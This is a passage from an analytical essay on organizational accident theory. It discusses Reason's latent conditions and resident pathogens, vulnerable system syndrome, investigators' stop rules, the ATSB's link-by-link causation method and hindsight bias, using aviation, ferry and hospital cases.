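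Reason's later work offers one way to restore the missing judgement. *Error enforcing conditions* found that in all ten accidents Reason had studied, people at higher levels had committed active failures, as had those at the sharp end. An investigator could therefore call management's refusal to fit the lights an active failure, though this stretches the term, because an active failure is supposed to do its harm at once and the refusal did none for well over a year. It is simpler to write that the missing lights were a latent condition and that refusing to fit them was a bad decision.

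### A rival definition based on rules

The organizational researchers Rangaraj Ramanujam and Paul Goodman kept the term "latent error" and defined it as an uncorrected deviation from a procedure or policy that has not directly caused harm but could contribute to it. In *The effects of discontinuous change on latent errors in organizations*, Ramanujam (2003) applied this definition to a financial institution's internal audit records. He found that abrupt, or discontinuous, change increased the number of latent errors, and that the size of the increase varied with how risky the work was.

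This definition lets researchers count latent errors without waiting for an accident. Disasters are rare, but people in every organization depart from procedures. Audit records also cover ordinary days, unlike Reason's nuclear industry figures.

Carroll, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Organizational Errors*, extended the approach to cases in which several members of an organization depart from its rules. Psych Safety's *Organizational Errors*, an online summary of their chapter, describes one such case at an American hospital, involving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. After a heparin overdose at an affiliated hospital in 2001, managers separated the different strengths of the drug and required staff to train in verifying doses. Five years later, over one weekend, five nurses independently gave six babies a thousand times the correct dose, and three of the babies died. Staff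 had probably gradually stopped checking because the precautions had worked for so long. Each check that a nurse skipped before that weekend would have been a latent error in Ramanujam and Goodman's sense, and an auditor who counted the skipped checks might have noticed that checking was declining.

The two definitions diverge when a weakness breaks no rule. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of a hospital that uses several types of infusion pump, the machine that delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. The variety makes programming mistakes more likely. Suppose the hospital bought each batch from the cheapest supplier, as its purchasing policy required. The mixture of pumps is a latent condition in Reason's sense, because it can lie dormant until a hurried nurse has to use an unfamiliar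 keypad. It is not a latent error in Ramanujam and Goodman's sense, because everyone followed the rules.

Ramanujam and Goodman's term "latent error" also covers some cases that Reason's "latent condition" does not. If a nurse skips the check on one dose and the dose happens to be right, they would call the omission a latent error. For Reason, it leaves nothing in the system that could hurt the next patient, although a general habit of skipping checks would be a latent condition.

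Reason's definition is more useful for investigating accidents, because procedures can themselves be the problem. At Eastern Air Lines, the mechanics' ten-second leak test broke no rule on the work card, but it was too short to reveal a leak. A definition based on deviations from procedure would miss that weakness, and it would let a company reduce its latent errors by deleting rules. Woods and colleagues also point out that written procedures often differ substantially from the dilemmas and constraints of the workplace, so some deviations an auditor counts may be sensible adjustments.

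### How health professionals understood the terms

Health care widely adopted Reason's ideas, but often without Wreathall's distinction. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, uses "latent errors" and lists "bad management decisions" among them. AHRQ treats "latent error" and "latent condition" as synonyms and defines both as "less apparent failures of organization or design". Under that definition, a latent condition is again a failure, even when it results from a reasonable decision like the hospital's budget.

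Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested how people who worked with the model understood it. He recruited volunteers at a health-care quality conference in Amsterdam in October 2004 and through websites over the following months. He received 159 usable questionnaires and analysed those from the 85 people who said they were quite or very familiar with the model. Most worked in health policy or quality management, and they came from 31 countries. Perneger showed them Reason's 2000 diagram with its labels hidden and asked what a hole represented. They could tick as many answers as they liked.

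| What a hole represents | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A weakness in defences against error | 63.5% |
| An opportunity for error | 62.4% |
| A latent error | 32.9% |
| An unsafe act | 20.0% |
| A loss due to an error | 5.9% |

Perneger regarded the first four answers as correct. Most respondents understood that a hole was some kind of weakness, but only a third connected it with latent errors and only a fifth with unsafe acts. He concluded that people use the name "Swiss cheese model" without realizing that others mean something different by it.

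The low figure for latent errors is less damning than it looks, because respondents could have understood the diagram and still not ticked that answer. Someone who had ticked "a weakness in defences" might have thought it covered latent errors. Perneger also asked about a "latent error", although the article that contained the diagram used "latent condition", so a respondent who accepted Wreathall's argument had a good reason to leave that box empty. Reason had also written in that article that holes "arise for two reasons", active failures and latent conditions. Taken literally, this means that active failures and latent conditions cause holes rather than being holes, so a careful reader could have rejected two of the answers that Perneger counted as correct.

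## Resident pathogens and vulnerable system syndrome

If even sound decisions leave weaknesses behind, every organization will have some, and its safety will depend partly on whether people find them before a local trigger sets them off. Reason based his argument that people could find them on a comparison of latent failures to pathogens in the body, and he called these failures *resident pathogens*. Larouzee and Le Coze trace the idea to the two years he spent studying medicine before he turned to psychology.

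### Five assumptions

Reason drew five general assumptions from the comparison in 1990:

1. The likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of pathogens in the system. Every system has some, but the more it has, the more likely they are to meet the local triggers that complete an accident.
2. Systems contain more pathogens if they are complex, opaque and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Simpler systems probably need fewer pathogens to produce an accident, because they have fewer defences.
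3. The higher a person's position in an organization, the greater that person's opportunity to create pathogens.
4. Nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but people with enough access to a system and enough knowledge of it can assess its pathogens.
5. Safety specialists would therefore do better to find and neutralize latent failures than to concentrate on preventing active ones.

The claim about seniority is the easiest to accept, since directors' decisions reach every department. The claim about numbers is much bolder, because it assumes that latent conditions can be counted. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of Reason's 2008 book, discusses a death at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham that shows how hard it is to count them.

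In January 2001 a junior doctor there injected vincristine, a cancer drug, into the spine of an 18-year-old who had largely recovered from leukaemia. Vincristine is meant to be injected into a vein, and in the spine it usually causes irreversible nerve damage. The doctor supervising the injection had been in his post for three days and was not supposed to be doing clinical work yet. The hospital's protocol required staff to pack the spinal and intravenous drugs separately and give them on different days, but somebody had put both in one package because the patient often missed appointments and was unlikely to come twice. The patient died just over three weeks later.

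One investigator could count the shared package as one latent condition, while another could count two: a protocol that did not suit patients who missed appointments, and staff who felt free to work around it. Reason's definition gives no basis for choosing between these counts. A laboratory can count bacteria because they are separate cells, but investigators must choose how to divide an organization's weaknesses into units.

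Even an agreed count would not fix the risk. Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each of which fails 5% of the times it is needed, and each latent condition adds ten percentage points to the failure rate of one defence. If the plant has six latent conditions and all of them affect the same defence, the chance that all three defences fail together is

0.65 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16%.

If two of the six affect each defence, it is

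0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 1.6%.

The number of latent conditions is the same, but the risk is nearly ten times as high. Adding a latent condition to a given system will still usually make an accident more likely, which is a weaker version of Reason's claim. That justifies removing latent conditions, but not ranking organizations by how many they have.

The assumption about complexity makes such rankings even harder. If a complex system has more pathogens but also needs more of them to fail, a nuclear plant with forty could be safer than a workshop with five. Reason also wrote that elaborate layers of protection make a system "opaque to those who control it", so a company that adds a defence may also add places for latent conditions to go unnoticed.

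The word "pathogen" is also misleading because it suggests an invader that a doctor could kill without hurting the patient. The shared package in Nottingham came from an ordinary wish to help, and so did the supervision, since the new doctor stepped in when nobody else seemed to be free. Reason called this "the lethal convergence of benevolence". His 1990 paper also compared accidents to cancer and heart disease, which fit better than infection because they develop largely from the body's own tissues. Removing a by-product of normal work usually has a downside. If the hospital had strictly enforced its two-day rule, this patient might have missed part of his treatment.

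Repeated accidents of the same kind give some support to the claim that people can assess latent conditions in advance. In *Diagnosing “vulnerable system syndrome”* (2001), Reason, Jane Carthey and Marc de Leval counted 13 fatal incidents since 1975 involving drugs injected into the spine. The same factors recurred, including how drugs travelled from the pharmacy to the ward, junior doctors' poor training, and the design and labelling of syringes. A hospital that had never had such a death could check itself for all of these. But the list came from deaths elsewhere, so it supports the claim only for known types of weakness, not for new ones that haven't yet killed anyone.

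Reason's recommendation to concentrate on latent failures is justified only if people can find them and if removing them prevents more harm than working on active failures does, for the same money and effort. The second condition is plausible given his argument about types and tokens, but it needs its own evidence.

### The test that Reason set

Reason called his own resident pathogen comparison "far from being a workable theory", with terms that were still "unacceptably vague". He also worried that it resembled accident-proneness theory, which researchers had largely abandoned.

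The theory of accident proneness held that some people have more accidents than others because of lasting personal characteristics. But chance alone also produces unequal records. If 100 workers have 50 accidents in a year purely at random, about 61 of them will have none and about nine will have two or more. Those nine may look accident-prone, but the label means something only if the same people have more accidents than others again the following year. Researchers found that some people were more liable to accidents than others, but Reason described them as a "club" whose membership changed rapidly. Attempts to identify an accident-prone personality mostly failed.

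Latent failures would suffer the same fate, he wrote, if investigators could identify them only in retrospect, for a particular accident in a particular system. To avoid this, someone had to find a general set of indicators of an organization's health, comparable to a white cell count or a blood pressure reading, and then show clear connections between these indicators and accidents, across many kinds of system and many kinds of accident.

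As initial evidence, Reason cited a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén that compared safe companies with otherwise similar unsafe ones. Top management's concern with safety distinguished the two groups best, followed by an effective safety information system. This is the right sort of comparison because it includes companies with good records, but it covers a much narrower range of systems than Reason asked for.

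In 2006 Reason appeared to give up on testing altogether. He conceded the Swiss cheese model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and said the same was true of Freud's model. Larouzee and Le Coze accept this and defend Reason's model as a picture that people with different kinds of expertise can share.

The 1990 test still applies despite the concession, because the two concern different claims. The Swiss cheese model describes accidents that have already happened, whereas the pathogen comparison includes a prediction that could prove false: organizations with worse indicators will have more accidents.

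Reason later weakened the prediction as well. In *In Search of Safety*, another chapter of the 2008 book, he wrote that the relationship between an organization's vulnerability and its number of accidents was likely to be "a very tenuous one". He compared a resistant organization to an egg inside a bowl on a tray, and a vulnerable one to an egg balanced on top of the upturned bowl. A hard enough tilt can still tip the first egg out, and with luck the second will stay in place.

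Where accidents are rare, a weak relationship is almost impossible to detect. Suppose that 100 well-run plants each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a major accident in any year, and that 100 badly run plants each have twice that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents is one in the first group and two in the second. About four times in ten, the badly run plants would have no more accidents than the well-run ones, so a researcher who found no difference would have learned very little. Reason pointed out that in aviation and nuclear power, one can learn little about how safe an organization is from its having no accidents.

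He proposed a more practical standard, that models of safety need not be literally true so long as they lead to measures that make a system more resistant to its hazards. But checking whether a measure has done that still requires a way to gauge resistance without waiting for accidents, which the indicators were supposed to provide.

### Blame, denial and the wrong kind of excellence

In 1990 Reason could suggest only very general indicators, such as the range of safety information that reached senior executives and what they did with it. He classified their responses using a scheme from the American social scientist Ron Westrum. An organization may deny a problem, for instance by punishing whoever reported it; repair it locally, by disciplining an operator or modifying one piece of equipment; or reform the system as a whole. By this standard, Eastern Air Lines was making local repairs when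 it retrained or disciplined one mechanic after another.

Reason, Carthey and de Leval developed these ideas into what they called *vulnerable system syndrome*, a cluster of three habits that make an organization more prone to accidents: blaming front-line individuals, denying that the system has weaknesses that provoke errors, and single-mindedly pursuing the wrong kind of excellence.

They considered blame the most tenacious of these and traced it to four psychological tendencies. People explain others' failures by character rather than circumstances, and assume that others were free to act differently. They believe that bad things happen to bad people. They also show hindsight bias, judging an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. Organizations have their own motives for blaming individuals, because the last person's error is the easiest to find and stopping there limits the institution's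 responsibility. According to a Flight Safety Foundation review (2009) of Reason's 2008 book, managers who think this way respond with posters, retraining and another procedure banning the latest unsafe act.

The 2001 paper uses a real overdose and a hypothetical hospital response to show how each habit reinforces the others. A nurse changing a syringe sets a morphine pump incorrectly, and the patient dies. The hospital uses two similar pumps, one marked in millimetres per hour and the other in millimetres per day, and she has applied the rule for one to the other. Setting an hourly pump as if it were a daily one delivers the drug 24 times too fast.

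Staff had caught two similar mistakes shortly before. The chief pharmacist and two consultants had then asked for a single standard pump, but managers refused because the cost would have made the hospital miss its financial targets. Instead, they retrained the nurses and circulated a memo. All three nurses had been working on understaffed shifts. After the death, managers suspended the nurse, gave her a written warning and retrained her.

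Once managers have dealt with the nurse, they believe the danger is gone and come to regard anyone who disagrees as a troublemaker. Blame thus encourages denial, which leaves them free to concentrate on costs and efficiency, the measures by which they expect to be judged. The financial targets rule out new pumps, so retraining is the only affordable response to the next mistake, which will again look like a nurse's fault.

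Managers pursue the wrong kind of excellence when the figures they try to improve are poor measures of danger. In a second invented example, a hospital meets its targets for waiting lists and bed occupancy but ignores surgeons' warnings that experienced staff are leaving. Agency nurses who do not know the hospital's routines replace those staff, and infections increase.

Reason, Carthey and de Leval recommended *double-loop learning*, in which managers question their basic assumptions as well as the act that came just before the harm. Using it, managers at the first hospital would have asked why the wards had two kinds of pump.

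Invented hospitals can illustrate how the cycle might work, but they can't show how often it occurs. The treatment of the mechanics at Eastern Air Lines is a real example of part of the cycle. The paper bases the syndrome on investigations of disasters and describes every organization as having it to some degree. If so, investigators will find blame and denial behind almost any disaster, whether or not these make disasters more likely. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to measure how badly different organizations are affected and compare their accident records.

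### The checklist

Carthey (2001), in *Institutional resilience in healthcare systems*, gave hospitals a way to assess themselves, the Checklist for Assessing Institutional Resilience (CAIR). Its 20 items combine three qualities (commitment, competence and "cognisance", or awareness of the dangers) with four areas of management (principles, policies, procedures and practices). Reason used the same scheme for airlines in *The Dimensions of Organisational Resilience to Operational Hazards*, his slides for a British Airways conference in May 2001. Two of his indicators were that senior managers discuss safety regularly, not just after a bad event, and that "messengers will be rewarded not shot".

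Each item on the hospital checklist scores 1, 0.5 or 0. A total from 8 to 15 suggests moderate to high resistance to hazards, and a total below 5 suggests moderate to high vulnerability. The paper does not interpret totals between 5 and 8. It describes 16 or more as probably too good to be true.

The checklist relies on self-assessment, and managers in denial would sincerely give their hospital high marks, so it could miss the organizations that need it most. The paper sensibly suggests comparing the answers of people at different levels and in different professions, and treating wide disagreement as a warning. The total score also has the same weakness as a count of pathogens, because it gives every item equal weight and ignores how the items combine.

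The paper states that the checklist is "not a tried and tested measure", and no published study appears to have tested it since. *Healthcare resilience*, a 2023 synthesis of earlier reviews, reports that nobody had validated any of the current measures either. Two of the measures it cites rate countries' readiness for epidemics, and many rich countries that scored well on them did very badly in the COVID-19 pandemic.

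A more recent hospital questionnaire has had some testing. *From theory to measurement* describes how the developers began with 124 items, cut them to 63, gave those to 221 Australian hospital staff and kept 40. They used factor analysis to check whether people's answers group together as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show whether the questionnaire can identify the hospitals that harm more patients.

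Hospitals are much better than nuclear plants for studying that connection, because harm is common in them. Reason estimated that treatment injures or kills about 10% of acute-care patients. If a low-scoring hospital harmed 12% of its patients and a high-scoring one 10%, a review of 5,000 records from each would find about 600 cases and 500 cases, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Researchers would need many hospitals and would have to adjust for how sick each hospital's patients were, but they would not have to wait decades for enough accidents.

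## How far back an investigation should go

An accident investigator knows what went wrong, whereas someone filling in a checklist has to guess which weaknesses will matter. But the investigator has to decide how far back to trace the causes, because every cause has causes of its own. The Herald of Free Enterprise capsized because its bow doors were open, and they were open because the assistant bosun was asleep. The captain did not know because the bridge had no lights to show whether the doors were closed, and it had no lights because managers had treated a request for them as a joke. An investigator could go on to ask why the company employed such managers, and why the government let ferries sail without door lights. Each cause can also have several causes. If each had three, going back four steps would produce 120 causes.

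Limiting an investigation to but-for causes, the factors without which the accident would not have happened, still leaves too many. Hopkins points out that a worker who had stayed at home would not have been hurt at work that day, which is true but unhelpful. The facts of the accident do not determine where to stop, so the investigator needs another criterion.

### Where investigators stop

The criterion for ending the search for causes is called a *stop rule*, and it may be written down or unstated. Rasmussen (1991) argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the stop rule has ethical and legal implications because the causes an investigation identifies depend on it. For example, the operator looks responsible if the search ends with the operator's actions.

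Under the three common stop rules Rasmussen described, an investigator stops when information runs out, when an unusual event seems a familiar enough explanation, or when a cause has a known remedy. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), an article for scuba divers, retells his example of a familiar explanation. Where people live in wooden houses with exposed wiring, they readily accept that a short circuit caused a fire, but where houses are brick, they ask what else went wrong, because a short circuit normally just blows a fuse.

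What seems familiar depends partly on training. Reiman and Rollenhagen credit the phrase "what you look for is what you find" to Erik Hollnagel, a critic of the Swiss cheese picture. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals on the premise that any manual reflects some theory of how accidents happen. An investigator who follows a manual that covers only the operator and the equipment is unlikely to discover that the training budget was too small.

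For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same three researchers also interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden about what they did in practice. Six worked in health care, four in road transport, and three each in rail, shipping, nuclear power and the national workplace safety authority, according to the report of a follow-up project, *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then what?") (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012). Many of them stopped at what the researchers called "preventable causes", the level at which the investigators could find a remedy that was practical at the time.

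In a summary with the same title as the 2010 paper, Hutchinson lists other stop rules that the investigators gave. Some stopped when they had ticked off all the facts, some when they had gone three steps up from the event, and some when they had about five remedies. Others stopped because money and time ran out. Investigators also struggled to interview people outside their own company, and managers who disliked criticism made it harder to examine management. Sometimes an investigation ended up supporting a change that the organization was already considering.

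Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common each of these rules is, but they do show that investigators can believe they are fixing whatever they find while in practice looking only for what they can fix. None of the 22 interviewees named poor investigation methods as a constraint, so a better manual would probably not have changed much. The researchers did not consider it foolish to look only for fixable causes. An investigator with two weeks and a small budget may do more good with five workable remedies than with a complete account of the causes. The harm comes later, if somebody adds up the causes in many such reports to explain why accidents happen, because the totals would partly reflect which remedies were cheap.

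*The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a larger questionnaire study of 108 Swedish investigators, suggests that the constraints are widespread. The investigators regarded staffing for investigations as rather scarce. They also disagreed about how far the "human factor" was the dominant cause of accidents, so two of them could begin investigating the same accident with different expectations about its cause.

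Organizations can at least make their stop rules explicit. *Identifying 'Investigative Blind Spots'* (Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson, 2020) describes workshops at LFV, the Swedish air traffic control provider, in which investigators examined their own work using cards that named likely obstacles. These included the stop rule, resistance to recommendations, and recommendations that would be "organisationally uncomfortable". The investigators liked the workshops, but the article gives no evidence that their later investigations went any further.

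### Why people think first of changing what someone did

When people explain an accident, they often imagine how it could have turned out differently if only the mechanic had looked or the officer had stayed on deck. Psychologists call this *counterfactual thinking*. People could mentally undo the accident by changing any of its but-for causes, such as the design of a part, the weather or the work schedule, but they tend to choose something that a person did.

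Psychologists tested this tendency in three experiments. They found that a social rule of thumb steers people's counterfactual thoughts towards human actions, and that those thoughts affect which remedies people choose. People who imagined avoiding the accident by changing what someone did favoured remedies that changed behaviour, and neglected other contributing factors.

This helps to explain why managers at Eastern Air Lines kept disciplining or retraining mechanics. The thought "if only he had checked for the rings" is correct, and it comes to mind more easily than "if only the rings had come in the same packet as the plug". Reason and his colleagues had traced the habit of blaming individuals to assumptions about character and free choice. The experiments add a cause that doesn't depend on hostility towards the worker. A manager who sympathizes with the mechanic can still think of his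 action first and order the same retraining.

The human action may well be a but-for cause, so the bias makes the finding incomplete rather than false. An investigator can guard against it by asking, before choosing a remedy, whether the accident would still have happened with different equipment, then with a different schedule, then with different instructions.

### Too far, or not far enough?

Reason had done as much as anyone to persuade investigators to look beyond the front line, but by 1997 he was worried that some had overdone it. They had traced the causes of accidents past the company to its regulators, and in some cases to the economy and society as a whole. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, a 2008 report on methods from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, quotes his remark that the pendulum "may have swung too far".

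He objected partly on practical grounds, because such causes are "beyond the reach of system managers". He also doubted that they explain much. Every organization has latent conditions, so the remote ones cannot explain why one organization had an accident and others did not. For example, every ferry company on a busy route wants its ships to leave on time. Even sailing with open doors does not fully explain why the Herald capsized, because the company's ships had done so at least five times before without capsizing. The differences that evening were closer to the event and included the ship's lowered bow.

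This is a good explanation of why the Herald capsized when other ships did not. But an investigator who wants to prevent accidents has to ask what would have kept the ship upright, and the answer can be something that all companies have in common. Suppose no ferry had door lights on the bridge. Their absence could not explain why the Herald capsized and another ship arrived safely, but the lights would probably still have saved the Herald, and fitting them everywhere would have protected the other ships too. Reason seems to have accepted something close to this. The ATSB reports that in 2006 he and two co-authors wrote that an effective prevention policy could address latent conditions even when nobody could connect them to an accident with certainty.

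According to the ATSB, Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) worried in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* that investigators who misapplied Reason's model could shift the blame from front-line operators to designers and managers. They also thought that investigators were neglecting the reasons for what operators did.

Young and colleagues used the example of a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a runway in Bangkok in September 1999. The captain had cancelled a *go-around*, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. They considered this the critical event. They complained that the ATSB had not explained the cancellation adequately, and that none of the organizational factors in its report had influenced it. The ATSB answered that the cancellation was one of five actions by the crew that had contributed. It had examined that action closely but lacked the evidence to explain it. It had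 traced the other four to working conditions and then to the organization, where somebody could make changes.

The answer is reasonable for preventing accidents, but it also illustrates two of Rasmussen's stop rules. The investigators stopped examining the captain's decision because they ran out of information, and most of their report dealt with the actions that pointed to a remedy. The report therefore says less about the unexplained decision, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that the decision mattered less.

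Other researchers think that investigations have hardly shifted towards organizational causes. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012) argue in *Accident investigation* that most investigations by companies and national accident boards still concentrate on technical faults and front-line actions. They contrast these with a few exceptions. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia went back some 22 years, to the first shuttle launch, and considered how decisions by the White House and Congress had affected safety. The inquiry into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery looked at the refinery's history before BP merged with its previous owner. Railway accident reports from three Scandinavian countries over two years fit the researchers' criticism, since they paid far more attention to equipment and individual actions than to organizations, regulators or governments.

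Both sides could be right, because Reason was describing the widening scope of inquiries into major accidents, whereas Dien and colleagues are describing routine practice. A few famous inquiries may go back too far even if thousands of ordinary ones examine little beyond the workplace.

Hopkins's criterion is that investigators should concentrate on causes somebody can control. This is a better guide to where to stop than a fixed number of steps, and it makes the stopping point depend on who will read the report. A refinery's safety manager cannot change federal law, so an internal investigation has little reason to analyse it, whereas a public inquiry may have good reason to because Congress can change the law.

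The criterion's weakness is that it accepts the present limits of control. If ten companies each leave a bad regulation out of their reports because they cannot change it, the regulator may never learn that the regulation contributed to ten accidents. The Human Diver proposes that reports state where they stopped and why. This would add only a sentence or two, and would let a regulator distinguish causes that investigators had ruled out from those they had decided not to pursue.

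### The Australian rule

In its 2008 report the ATSB set out an unusually explicit method for deciding which factors to include. It started with a *safety factor*, an event or condition that increases risk. A safety factor counted as *contributing* if, without it, one of three things would probably have been different:

- the accident would not have happened;
- its consequences would not have happened, or would have been less serious;
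- another contributing safety factor would not have occurred or existed.

"Probably" meant a likelihood of more than 66%, a definition that the ATSB took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

These definitions exclude many useless but-for causes. Suppose a train driver arrives ten minutes late, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but lateness does not make a train more dangerous, so it is not a safety factor. The ATSB also required a meaningful connection between the factor and the accident. If a crew takes off in a crosswind above the permitted limit and hits something that maintenance workers left on the runway, exceeding the limit increased the risk but had nothing to do with the collision.

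The third condition in the definition matters most for latent conditions because it allows an investigator to work backwards one link at a time, testing each factor only against the next one in the chain. The ATSB called this the *link-by-link* approach. Courts, coroners and most other safety investigators instead test each factor against the accident itself.

In the ATSB's example, a shift roster leaves a ship's first mate tired, and his tiredness causes the mistake that runs the ship aground. The table adds an invented fourth factor, the company's failure to check its rosters for fatigue. The four factors are assumed to form a single chain, with investigators judging each link separately. The likelihood that the ship would not have run aground without a given factor is then the product of the likelihoods for the links between that factor and the grounding.

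| Factor | Links to the grounding | Each link 70% likely | Each link 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mate's mistake | 1 | 70% | 90% |
| The mate's fatigue | 2 | 49% | 81% |
| The shift roster | 3 | 34% | 73% |
| No check of rosters for fatigue | 4 | 24% | 66% |

If each link is 70% likely, every factor passes the ATSB's test, but the probability that a factor made the difference to the grounding falls to 49% after two links and 24% after four. On these figures, the ship would probably have run aground even if the company had checked its rosters, yet the report would still list the missing check as a contributing safety factor. Each link would have to be about 84% likely for a factor four links away to be more likely than not to have made the difference.

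Real accidents rarely consist of a single chain, and a factor that acts by more than one route can matter more than the table suggests. Suppose the same roster also tired the lookout, who failed to notice the mate's mistake, and that the ship would have been safe if either man had been alert enough to do his job. Each route from the roster to a man's failure has two links, so at 70% per link a better roster would have had a 49% chance of preventing each failure. If the two routes are independent, the chance that it would have prevented at least one is

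1 − 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 74%.

Decisions that weaken several defences at once, the kind that most concerned Reason, can therefore pass a test against the accident itself. An investigator can find this out only by tracing all the routes from the decision to the accident, not by listing separate links.

### The Bureau's defence

The ATSB acknowledged in its report that two links, each with a probability of 67%, could leave a connection of only 45%, and that for remote factors investigators may be able to say only that the accident "may" not have happened without them. It replied that many links are stronger than the minimum, and that the link-by-link approach suits its purpose of preventing accidents rather than deciding who was responsible.

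The paper's main argument is that requiring investigators to link each factor to the accident makes the most useful findings the hardest to justify. Correcting the way an airline writes its procedures protects many more people than correcting one faulty procedure, but the connection with any particular crash is weaker. An investigator who has to prove that connection will tend to report the pilot's mistake and stop there. The ATSB's predecessor used a stricter definition of significant factors, and its reports rarely included organizational ones.

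The standard of proof for each causal link also affects how far back an investigation goes. Hopkins accepts a link if it is more likely than not, and has traced several industrial accidents to problems at high levels. Peter Ladkin, who also works link by link, demanded near certainty and found few causes beyond the failed defences. Some of the disagreement about how far back causes go therefore comes from different standards of proof.

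The ATSB added a stop rule to keep investigators from going back indefinitely. They should continue, if the budget allows, while they are finding significant problems that somebody could practicably address, and stop when they reach factors that no organization could reasonably be expected to deal with. For example, a report would not normally criticize a small railway for lacking automatic train protection if it could not afford it. The rule made an exception for intolerable risks. Investigators could also describe a wider problem as background, such as a national shortage of training pilots, so that readers would not put all the blame on one airline.

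This approach is sensible for finding hazards but less satisfactory for reporting them. The ATSB itself argued that a safety problem's importance depends on its future risk, whether or not it contributed to the accident. If so, investigators could report the roster problem as a danger without calling it a contributing factor, and the ATSB had a separate category for such findings. It preferred the "contributing" label partly because some organizations take a problem seriously only when they believe it was involved in an accident. But these organizations respond to the label partly because they take it to mean a stronger connection than the investigators have established. Reporting the estimated connection to the accident alongside each link would remove the misunderstanding, though it might also remove some of the pressure to act.

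The response to the investigation of a small airliner's crash near Lockhart River in Queensland, on 7 May 2005, showed how easily such misunderstandings arise. The ATSB concluded that weaknesses in how the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) supervised airlines had contributed to its failure to detect problems in the operator's safety management, and it traced further links from those problems to the crew. CASA's chief executive said publicly that he did not accept that CASA had "caused the errors on the flight deck", but the ATSB had not claimed this. CASA later agreed that the link-by-link approach was better for preventing accidents, but doubted that anyone could explain it in a press release or a few seconds of radio.

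### Was the method biased against organizations?

At the inquest into the Lockhart River crash, CASA argued that the ATSB's model was biased. The model was adapted from Reason's and had levels running from individual actions up to organizational influences. CASA said it was based on the assumption that there would always be an organizational influence to find, and so encouraged investigators to speculate until they had filled in every level.

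The ATSB replied that the model was only one source of questions. Investigators had to test whether each possible factor existed and had any influence, and they did not have to report a problem at every level. In most investigations they found none at the higher levels, and they seldom found fault with a regulator's supervision. In the Lockhart River case, the ATSB did not list poor teamwork between the pilots as a contributing factor, though many experts might have thought it a likely one, because there was no usable recording of what the pilots had said to each other.

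Most investigations left the upper levels empty, which is good evidence that the model doesn't force investigators to fill them. It is weaker evidence that investigators were right when they did find something there. The ATSB acknowledged that many of its investigations lacked the money to examine organizations in detail, so small budgets may partly explain the empty levels. A better test would be to give several teams the same evidence, have only some of them use the model, and compare how often each group found an organizational cause.

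The coroner had a different objection. He largely agreed with the ATSB's findings about the crash, but thought it misconceived to apply a figure like 66% to "the vagaries of human behaviour". The ATSB answered that the number was only a guide to what "probable" meant, and that a court's standard of "more likely than not" raises the same difficulty. That is a fair reply, but it limits what the table above can show, because if nobody can tell a 70% link from an 80% one, they also can't tell whether a factor four links away had a 24% or a 41% connection to the accident. The table does reliably show that the connection weakens with distance, and that a chain of four "probable" links is not enough to establish a probable cause.

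### Is hindsight a bias or an asset?

All these methods start from the accident and work backwards, so the investigator always knows the outcome. Suppose a chemical plant records a slightly low pressure reading on 200 days in a year, and on the last of those days there is an explosion. The investigator sees the reading as a warning that the operator ignored. Hindsight bias makes it hard to see it as the operator did, after 199 days on which the same reading had been harmless.

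According to Hopkins, Dekker regards this bias as one reason to distrust retrospective analysis. The investigation method in *The Field Guide* (Dekker, 2017) centres on reconstructing how the situation looked to the people involved as it unfolded. An action that seems inexplicable afterwards often makes sense given what the person knew at the time.

Hopkins replies that the answer depends on the purpose of the analysis. He accepts that hindsight is dangerous when deciding blame, especially in negligence cases, where a court may conclude too readily that a reasonable person would have foreseen the accident. But for someone trying to prevent the next accident, he calls hindsight "a virtue, not a vice", because it reveals what the participants could not see. He notes that Barry Turner, who studied how disasters develop unnoticed, wrote his doctoral thesis about turning hindsight into foresight.

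Hopkins is right that an investigator needs to know the outcome. If the engines had kept running, nobody would have known to examine how Eastern Air Lines issued its oil seals. But knowing the outcome is different from overestimating how predictable it was, and that overestimate can mislead even people who have no interest in blame. An investigator who thinks the low pressure reading was an obvious warning will recommend that operators pay more attention, while one who realizes that it was harmless on 199 days out of 200 will look for an instrument that can distinguish the dangerous reading from the others.

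Prevention and blame are also difficult to keep apart once a report is public. Australian law prevents the use of ATSB reports in civil and criminal proceedings. A study that the ATSB quotes found that lawyers in the United States regard the NTSB's findings on probable cause as a "roadmap to liability". An investigator there might use hindsight only to prevent accidents, but cannot control how others use the findings.

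Investigators can combine Dekker's method with Hopkins's by using them for different parts of the work. They can use hindsight to choose which events to examine, and reconstruct what people knew at the time to explain why they acted as they did. On the Eastern flight, the captain doubted his gauges when they showed that all three engines had lost their oil. The gauges were obviously right in hindsight, but three simultaneous leaks seemed almost impossible to the captain, who had no way of knowing that the same two mechanics had fitted all three plugs. An investigator who considered only that the gauges were right might tell pilots to trust their instruments. An investigator who also considered why the captain doubted them would have reason to recommend that different mechanics work on different engines, so that one misunderstanding could not disable them all.

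## The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

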